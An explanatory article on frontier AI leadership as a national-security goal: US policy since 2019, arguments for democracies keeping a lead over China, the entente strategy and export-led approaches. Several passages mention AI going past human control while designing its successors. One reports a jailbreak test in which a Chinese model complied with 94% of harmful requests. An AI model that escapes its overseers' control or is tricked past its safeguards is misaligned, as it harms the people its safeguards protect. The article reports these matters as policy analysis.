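# Frontier AI Leadership as a National-Security Goal for Democracies: The Case, the Critics and the Policies

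## What the goal of AI leadership means and where it came from

Frontier AI leadership is a national-security goal, above all in the United States. Its supporters claim that the United States and allied democracies must build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and stay ahead of their rivals, especially China. Presidents of both parties have made some version of the goal official policy since 2019, and it now affects chip exports, data-centre construction and diplomacy with allies and with Beijing.

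"Leadership" can mean having the best models. President Donald Trump came close to this meaning in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he pledged to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

AI leadership can also mean having the widest use of AI, at home and abroad. A country may own the best models while its soldiers and officials work with older ones. To close that gap, Trump gave the security agencies 120 days in the same memorandum to revise their purchasing. Abroad, the aim is commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, paired "promoting the global adoption of American technology" with protecting sensitive technology in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Export controls legally require exporters to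 get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad.

A third meaning is setting the rules for AI through technical standards, safety tests, and norms for what governments may do with it. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Joe Biden wrote that American success would depend on the country's role in building global norms as well as on the quality of its technology.

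These aims can conflict. Selling advanced chips abroad spreads American technology but also gives buyers the means to train competing models. In early 2026 the US government approved licensed sales to China of the H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. In the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, Brackett (2026) describes the conditions on those sales as an attempt to balance security against commerce, and reports that the decision started a substantial debate in Washington. People on both sides of such a debate can sincerely say they support American leadership.

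### Terms and the supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Biden's 2024 memorandum similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks (standard tests) or comparable assessments. There is no fixed threshold, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear.

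A country's lead is how far ahead its best models are of another country's, usually measured in months. If an American company releases a model in January and the first Chinese model of equal ability appears in September, the American lead at that point is eight months. The figure depends on which test is used and whether unreleased models are counted. It also covers only models, and a country can be years ahead in chips but months ahead in models, or ahead in both but slow to put either to military use.

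Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. During training, developers use computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on enormous quantities of text and other data. Once a model is trained, a country with more chips can serve more users and run more automated systems. In a 2024 White House memorandum, Biden wrote that to keep its lead in AI, the United States had to go on developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced AI computing facilities.

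An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Publishing weights complicates the goal of leadership because it gives away valuable technology but may also win users around the world. Biden's memorandum counted weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to copy or use, and directed agencies to help protect them from foreign spies. According to Brackett, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 brought the question of open weights to public attention. American companies release open models alongside their proprietary flagships, and the Trump administration wants American open models to become global standards.

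Behind every frontier model stands a supply chain that crosses several borders.

| Part of the chain | Leading companies | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |
| Competing models, many of them open-weight | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | China |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) | Taiwan |
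| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| Machines for making chips | ASML; Tokyo Electron | Netherlands; Japan |

A typical AI chip starts as an American design. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and the finished package includes memory that usually comes from South Korea. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. China has strong developers and a growing chip industry, but its chipmakers cannot buy those machines. The United States does not control the whole supply chain either. Brackett writes that a handful of companies, TSMC in particular, have outsize importance, and that successive administrations and Congress have encouraged new domestic chip factories for that reason. Apart from any moral case, there is a practical case for speaking of "democracies" in the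 plural, because the American position depends on what firms and governments in Taipei, Seoul, The Hague and Tokyo are willing to do.

The word "concentration" is used for two different worries about AI. Geographic concentration means that the leading AI developers are in one country or a few. Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states control AI and, through it, other people. If a dozen competing developers were based in California, under courts and a free press, they would be geographically concentrated but power would be fairly dispersed. A single company with data centres on five continents would be the reverse. Supporters of AI leadership openly want geographic concentration in democracies. Whether this also concentrates power is disputed, and governments themselves worry about it. In White House memorandum NSPM-11, Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies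 on single vendors" and directed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces rely.

### Official statements since 2019

Trump made the goal formal policy on 11 February 2019 with the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its premise was that the United States already led the world in AI research and deployment, and that continued leadership was of "paramount importance" to security, the economy and shaping the technology's growth worldwide in line with American values. The order covered all three meanings of leadership. It called for technological breakthroughs and open foreign markets for American AI companies, and gave the government's standards institute 180 days to plan its part in writing technical standards. It also called for a separate action plan, possibly classified,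 to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The 2019 order mentions allies and American values, but it names no rival country and does not use the word "democracies". It defines AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which reads oddly now. The order was largely a plan for government research, data and training, written before large language models had moved the centre of the field into a few companies.

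Talk of a race was already common. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said the country was potentially losing "the AI arms race" to China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, had just sent lawmakers an interim report linking AI developments to strategic competition with China. Within weeks, Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to the metaphor in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They argued that machine learning is a bundle of methods with uses from image recognition to composing music, and that it is far from clear what "winning" in it would mean. They feared that the metaphor would discourage the sharing of data and software and crowd out talks with China on nuclear command, military uses of AI and safety.

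Both authors accepted the goal itself. They called American leadership in AI "imperative" and superiority in the field "necessary but not sufficient", but added, "Leading, however, does not mean winning." They based part of their case on a 2019 forecast that AI would improve existing weapons only step by step for the foreseeable future. Officials in both later administrations expected far more from the technology, but the authors' question about the finish line does not depend on that forecast. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, made a related point after leaving office, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" to prevail in its technological rivalry with China.

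In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to organise itself to stay ahead of China in AI and in the chips that AI requires. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan recalled arguing at a commission event in summer 2021 that emerging technologies must "work for, not against, our democracies". Officials thus began to make the case in terms of democracy about two years after they began to make it in terms of leadership.

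The 2022 speech is better known for Sullivan's statement that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said American export controls had long followed a "sliding scale", on which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, and declared that approach out of date. Later writers often apply the phrase about the largest possible lead to AI as a whole, but Sullivan was speaking about logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. He did list AI among the computing technologies in which leadership was a national-security imperative. Under the old approach, the United States could let a rival advance as long as it advanced too, but seeking the largest possible lead gave it a reason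 to slow the rival down. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department issued the first of its broad export rules on advanced chips for China.

Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024 is the fullest official statement of the goal in its democratic form. He wrote that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" for the sake of useful military and intelligence applications, economic growth, and protection against strategic surprise. He also argued that American leadership would let like-minded countries and organisations act together against misuse and accidents, and check the spread of "digital authoritarianism". Losing the technological edge would, in his view, erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. Even in this version of the goal, the leader is the United States. Allies are partners in writing rules, but the memorandum has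 no plan for sharing the frontier itself with them.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and dropped much of this vocabulary within days. His order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His 2019 order had used the phrase "to sustain and enhance" about the country's "leadership position". Neither allies nor democratic values appear in the new text. His November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, opens by saying that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

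The two administrations also explained the American lead differently. Biden's memorandum credited a head start, private innovation, computing resources and, at some length, immigrant scientists and entrepreneurs. Trump's June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credited talent and the refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The two explanations support different policies for keeping the lead, and neither document offers evidence for choosing between them.

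NSPM-11 followed within days and rescinded Biden's memorandum. The resulting policy sought dominance but still appealed to values. Trump accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and barred American security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two June directives, after a period in which the administration had given companies a relatively free hand. But the policy dropped Biden's idea that the United States leads on behalf of a wider group of democracies and owes part of its success to the institutions it builds with them.

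### "Super intelligence" as an official term

Since September 2026 much of the federal government has used the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After a summit in Washington between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House said that the two had agreed on the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers.

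So far, SI legally means whatever federal law already calls AI, according to the order's full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, which would include a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. He said he changed the term because the new one better captures the technology's promise, while the newspaper connected the change with growing public hostility to AI.

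Researchers and companies had long used "superintelligence", one word, to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of major departments, sometimes on the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "AI". When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in November 2026 of "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it meant the advanced chips in today's data centres. It can therefore be unclear whether an official who promises American leadership in super intelligence means the present lead in chips and models or a contest to build machines that outthink everyone. The difference matters because some of the most serious arguments for and against racing apply only to such machines.

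### Positions in the debate

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits on the coalition's terms. Officials behind Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on exports, so that the rest of the world builds on American chips and models. Many safety researchers oppose the race itself because, they argue, fear of falling behind leads developers to take risks with systems they cannot yet control. Other critics care less about which country leads than about who within it would control the technology and what could restrain them. Allied governments and middle powers (states with money, talent or supply-chain strength in AI but no frontier developers on the American or Chinese scale) have to judge what they would gain from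 another country's lead. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether China is racing towards the same end, how many months the lead amounts to, and whether export controls and industrial policy lengthen it.

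## The case that democracies must hold the lead

Between June 2024 and June 2026, company leaders, researchers and former officials published a series of essays arguing that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. Several of them expect AI within a few years that can do most intellectual work better than people can. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), called such AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". None of these authors sets out the argument as a list, but it comes down to six premises:

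1. AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states.
2. It will remove the human enforcers on whom repression depends.
3. The countries where developers build the most advanced AI will shape its rules.
4. China is the only near rival to the United States.
5. A large lead leaves room for caution and bargaining, and a close race does not.
6. Government policy can secure a large lead.

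If all six hold, democracies should act now to get well ahead of China and stay there.

### Military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI will upset the balance of power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his view, a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but nothing would make up for falling behind in superintelligence. He predicted that billions of automated scientists, working day and night, would complete decades of weapons research in a few years, and that robots would then build the weapons in enormous numbers.

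Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might let the leader find and destroy even a rival's nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

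The Gulf War shows what a 20-year lead in weapons can do, but it is no evidence that a two-year lead in AI would produce a 20-year lead in weapons, since armies must also test, build and deploy what researchers design. Aschenbrenner concedes that these steps could slow things down, but replies that a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so great that its holder could dominate the whole world. People who favour racing rarely use the term, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out. Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive" economic and military advantage, while Amodei wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority" and gave economic benefits an equal place in his plan.

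Amodei has since used stronger language. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he responds to the objection that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. He argues that AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces or disable the satellites that detect launches. He is unsure that any of this is feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

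The case for holding the lead assumes that AI will soon be transformative. If AI were not transformative, a lead in it would be valuable, like a lead in any other industry, but hardly a reason to reorganise foreign policy. Timing matters too, because today's lead would probably count for little if transformative AI were 30 years away. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it expects transformative AI by 2028. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) takes no position on how near AI of human level or beyond may be, so its case is narrower. It supports preparing defences now but leaves open whether governments should push to build the most powerful systems.

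### Repression without enforcers

A dictator today needs soldiers, police and informers, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a surveillance system could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Aschenbrenner argues that such a regime might never end, because robotic police and soldiers controlled by one leader would rule out coups and revolts. Anthropic points to Xinjiang as evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with better tools. State security agencies there already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

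This premise ties the argument to democracy. Without it, China would have as good a reason to seek the lead as the United States, and people elsewhere would have less reason to prefer one winner to the other. Aschenbrenner says his case rests on more than the superiority of his own side's values. He writes that he does not know which values are right, so he prefers a society that can find and correct its mistakes.

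But a lead alone would do little for people who live under such a regime. A government can watch its citizens with a model that is a year out of date. Amodei acknowledges that even if no power could overcome the others, each could still repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To prevent that, democracies would have to deny autocracies advanced AI or use their lead to force changes within those countries. Amodei hopes for some of both. Aschenbrenner would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs as part of a settlement, which would leave repression there untouched.

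### Rules and rivals

Anthropic argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and so help determine whose security it protects. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed. He wrote that countries that export AI also export values, and that if authoritarian governments led in AI, they would force foreign companies to share their users' data.

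Anthropic's evidence concerns safety. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a well-known jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures show a difference between companies but not that the form of government caused it, and Anthropic itself reports growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers. If the location of AI developers did not shape the rules, importing countries could set their own conditions for AI from anywhere, and a lead would matter only for military and economic power.

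Anthropic focuses on China because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented developers close to the frontier. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible abusers of AI because it combines technical skill, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. Other autocracies have large data centres but no frontier developers, so he worries about them less.

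Having a single rival makes the policy manageable, because governments can aim export controls at one country's chip supply. The controls would achieve much less if several autocracies had strong developers and chip industries of their own. The case for new policy also depends on the rival being close behind. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more, and few people would see a need for new policy if it were ten years.

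### Time for caution and bargaining

These authors want a wide lead. Aschenbrenner expects a period when AI systems design their own successors and people struggle to keep control of them. The leading country might then need to pause development for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He argues that a country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would rush on for fear of China.

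Anthropic similarly argues that in ordinary commerce, companies with a close rival feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. A large lead should also help diplomacy, because a rival that knows it cannot win has more reason to accept terms.

The premise that a longer lead gives the leader more time to be cautious lets people who fear advanced AI support building it quickly. Without it, a one-week lead might be as useful as a two-year lead, and someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would have little reason to support the effort. This reasoning depends on the leader using the extra time for caution. Aschenbrenner would rely on a government project to ensure this, and Amodei on mandatory safety tests.

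The case for holding the lead also assumes that people can learn to control advanced AI systems in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". It notes that the doctrine depends on the builders keeping control of the superintelligence. If they cannot, it matters little who builds it first.

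Finally, the argument depends on governments being able to produce a large lead. If they can't, they would do better to prepare defences or seek agreements. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic emphasise different ways to produce that lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making enough usable chips and could build power stations faster than the United States. He saw American developers' poor protection against espionage as the urgent weakness. Anthropic holds that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data they need but lack chips, and that export controls are therefore the strongest tool.

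### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy and peace in the same way, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" was that democracies could make that outcome more likely through the entente strategy, which he credited to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

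Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and to offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to a widening group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the benefits than continuing to compete. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses.

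Amodei wrote that the result could at best be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also expected uncensored information and AI tools for dissidents to weaken autocracies from within. But a government that expects the benefits of AI to bring about its fall has a strong reason to refuse the bargain and go on competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

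Altman had already called for an American-led coalition that July. He saw "no third option": the future would either be shaped by the United States and its allies or be authoritarian. He asked for stronger security at AI companies, many more data centres and power stations, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms. Possible models for the last of these included the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that coordinates internet addresses, which the American government set up in 1998 and later became independent. Altman also suggested a fund from which countries that followed "democratic AI protocols" could pay for more computing capacity.

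*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* has four authors, who came more from the security establishment than from the AI companies, though one of them, Eric Schmidt, had once run Google. Zelikow and colleagues proposed a defensive "base camp", meaning the ability to find out what the worst governments and groups could do with the best AI, and to prepare countermeasures. This would include building dangerous models under strict security to learn what an enemy could build. A small circle of allies would do the work, starting with the American and British AI safety institutes. Other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would not automatically be included. The defence body would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI companies.

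A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. Here the authors considered an updated Atoms for Peace, in which the leading AI countries would share benefits with states that accepted safeguards. They declined to endorse it, writing that the original had notable failures as well as successes and that governments had not yet settled how they would relate to their own companies.

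### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published two pictures of the world in 2028. The company warned that calling the competition a race can suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It described a continuing contest on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
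- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

Anthropic considers model intelligence most important because the most capable models will have the largest geopolitical effects and also attract customers. But China could still gain the advantage with slightly weaker AI by putting it to work faster and selling it cheaply around the world. Anthropic calls resilience important but does not develop the point.

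| | Democracies far ahead | China close to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | Chinese models trail by only a few months |
| Chips | Enforcement frustrates smuggling and overseas access; Chinese chipmakers remain years behind | Chinese developers still get American chips through loopholes and looser controls |
| Use at home | AI brings unprecedented growth | China puts AI to work faster across its economy and armed forces |
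| World market | American AI supports the global economy; Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread with cheap, adequate models |
| Cyber security | Defenders close off Chinese access to networks | Chinese military hackers reach critical infrastructure in most countries |
| Rules | Democracies have time to set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the favourable scenario, a breakthrough model that an American company releases in 2028 has no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. The lead also reinforces itself, because it attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries writing the rules, and because talented researchers keep moving to where the best work happens. In the unfavourable scenario, democracies gain no security advantage from developing the technology first. China can even export its own older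 chips, because its developers get American chips by buying them under licence, smuggling them in and renting them abroad.

Anthropic asks for three policies to reach the favourable scenario. The first is to close gaps in export controls by acting against smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment and servicing. Anthropic also wants more money to enforce these controls.

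The second is to stop unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Congress could make the practice clearly illegal, and companies could share intelligence about it with one another and the government.

The third is to promote exports of American chips and models, to leave fewer openings for Chinese suppliers. Anthropic writes that if the United States and its allies act on chip access and distillation, it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

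American policy accounts for almost all of the difference between the scenarios. Anthropic does not describe a 2028 in which Washington adopts all three policies and China catches up anyway, or one in which it adopts none and China still falls behind. The company supports its confidence by pointing out that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint, and that years of heavy state spending have not ended that shortage. But the scenarios only illustrate the premise that policy can secure the lead, without testing it.

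### Amodei's coalition in 2026

A month later Amodei described what members of a democratic coalition would do. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies could meet compatible standards. They would also spread the economic benefits of AI, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines, and cooperate if job losses in one economy threatened others. They would defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and intelligence. Each member would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

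In 2024 Amodei asked countries to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. By 2026 he also wanted members to adopt safeguards at home that limit their own governments. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, while staying outside became steadily less attractive. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a member had broken the rules, which would be an awkward question if that member were the United States.

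He also dismissed treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world. He thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons and may matter more. In his January essay, he had compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Anthropic did endorse exports in its May paper, but alongside tighter controls on China.

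### Disagreements among supporters

Supporters disagree about who should build the AI. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be leading the development of superintelligence, with the main companies merging more or less voluntarily into a national effort. He doubted that a start-up could keep Chinese spies out, and thought it reckless to leave such power with an individual chief executive. He also thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week and leaders had to make life-or-death decisions on unclear evidence. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, though he also called the project "the only sane" option.

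Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect of public institutions matching the money and staff of private companies, and proposed a partnership between the two. Amodei would leave development with the companies but regulate their most advanced models like aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block the model's release. Altman's op-ed contains no comparable demand, and GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

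The authors also mean different things by a lead for "democracies". Zelikow and colleagues want an allied enterprise from the beginning, because no single country has all the talent, technology and finance. Aschenbrenner wants allies too, but under American leadership and with the computing clusters in the United States. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every developer at the frontier is American, and the other democracies are suppliers, customers and partners in writing rules.

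Advocates differ most sharply over when to deal with China. In 2024, Altman called for an ongoing dialogue. Zelikow and colleagues would keep China out of the sensitive defence work but welcome it into the wider suppliers' group if it created a safety institute. They did not expect quick results from arms control, since the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks these are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

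Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China a deal until it was clear that the United States would win. He thinks an earlier treaty is unrealistic because either side could secretly break it and gain a permanent advantage within months. But waiting is also dangerous, because China would have the strongest reason to attack American data centres just before its defeat became certain. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. An earlier deal might reduce that danger, but by his reasoning neither side could rely on it.

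### The objection from commercial interest

Several of these authors stand to gain if governments accept their argument. Chip controls hold back the Chinese competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on distillation would protect the two companies' products, and the data centres and power stations that Altman asked for would help OpenAI expand. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

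Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, criticised Anthropic's May paper in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*. He argued that ranking intelligence above adoption and distribution suits a company that sells closed frontier models, while most businesses would settle for 80% of the capability at 20% of the price. He accused Anthropic of using a real Chinese threat to justify safety rules that only it could easily satisfy, and of wanting to restrict open-source AI broadly. But he supported stronger enforcement of chip controls and defences against distillation.

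The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety legislation, also attacked Altman, but for proposing too little on safety. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, its director called better cybersecurity and clear export controls insufficient. In October 2024, the group complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* that Altman's agenda had centred on getting government money for himself and offered no concrete safety proposals.

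Amodei responds by asking for limits on companies like his own. His January essay listed AI companies among those that might misuse AI to seize power, below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies and other states with large data centres. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. He also reported that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

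The rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups and universities would be exempt. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation but stopped short of asking for a general ban on open-weight models.

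These proposals are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors. But Anthropic still has a commercial interest in controls on China, since a company can accept costs at home and still profit when its government holds back foreign rivals. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for a public share offering in the same month Amodei's essay appeared.

An AI company's motive for arguing that democracies must lead does not make its premises false, and Zelikow and colleagues argued for democratic advantage without running a frontier AI company. But the people making this case are a small, connected group, and two of those colleagues, Cuéllar and Matheny, later commented on drafts of Amodei's June essay. The objection about motive is strongest where outsiders depend on the companies for the facts. For example, Anthropic can see the fraudulent accounts that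 harvest its models' outputs, but few others can judge how much Chinese developers gain from this harvesting.

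## The case for leading by selling American technology to the world

Other supporters of American leadership think a country leads when the world's companies and governments build on its chips, data centres and models. This group includes Nvidia, much of the Trump administration and several conservative writers. They argue that selling widely would secure this lead, and that broad restrictions would send customers to competitors. They accept some limits on what China may buy, but they worry more about losing market share than about a narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models.

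### How sales would secure the lead

Suppose a Brazilian bank rents Nvidia chips to run an American model. Its engineers write software with Nvidia's programming tools, so switching to Huawei's chips later would mean adapting and retesting the code. Other local firms hire people with the same skills and sell products that work with the same system. The bank's payments help its American suppliers fund research on the next generation of products, which attracts more customers. When companies and governments agree on technical standards, they tend to start from products already in use. After some years, it would be expensive for the country to switch away from American technology, which would give Washington influence there.

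Scale may matter more in AI than in most industries. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that developers use data and feedback from users to improve a model, and that other companies build software and expertise around it. By this reasoning, when the United States refuses a sale, it loses both the customer's money and feedback to a rival.

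These ties probably hold customers to chips more firmly than to models. A company that uses a model over the internet can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to whichever model the customer picks, Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models, according to an article in Lawfare, a national-security publication. The article suggests that trying to keep a lead by denial may have sped up its loss. But OpenRouter's customers could also choose American models, so chip controls contributed at most by pushing Chinese developers to make cheaper models. An early American share of the market did not keep these customers. They also shop around, so the figure is weak evidence about companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

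Supporters of wide sales also appeal to history. The American Conservative points to American operating systems, cloud services and financial services, which became global standards because people abroad wanted them. A columnist in the Hindustan Times writes that video-game players helped bring about the chips behind today's American AI. He also recalls that he and a Clinton administration official worried that China would use the PlayStation 2 to model nuclear explosions.

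In remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned against ceding AI infrastructure to China as the United States had done with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. The 5G example supports his claim that infrastructure markets matter, but it is weaker evidence that export controls cause the United States to lose such markets, because Huawei had built much of its position before Washington restricted American companies from supplying it in 2019.

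### The AI Action Plan and the exports programme

The Trump administration made exports part of its AI strategy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* said the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The country already led in data centres, chip performance and models, and the Plan aimed to turn that advantage into "an enduring global alliance". In a statement released with the Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the policy would ensure that the world continued to run on American technology (White House, 2025).

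In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full from AGORA, officials applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, which they said have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Many businesses and governments hold data they cannot send to an outside company, but they can run an open model on their own machines. If the best open model is Chinese, these users have a reason to choose it.

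The Plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It favors selling to allies and partners while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. Its argument for exports therefore does not extend to selling advanced chips to China.

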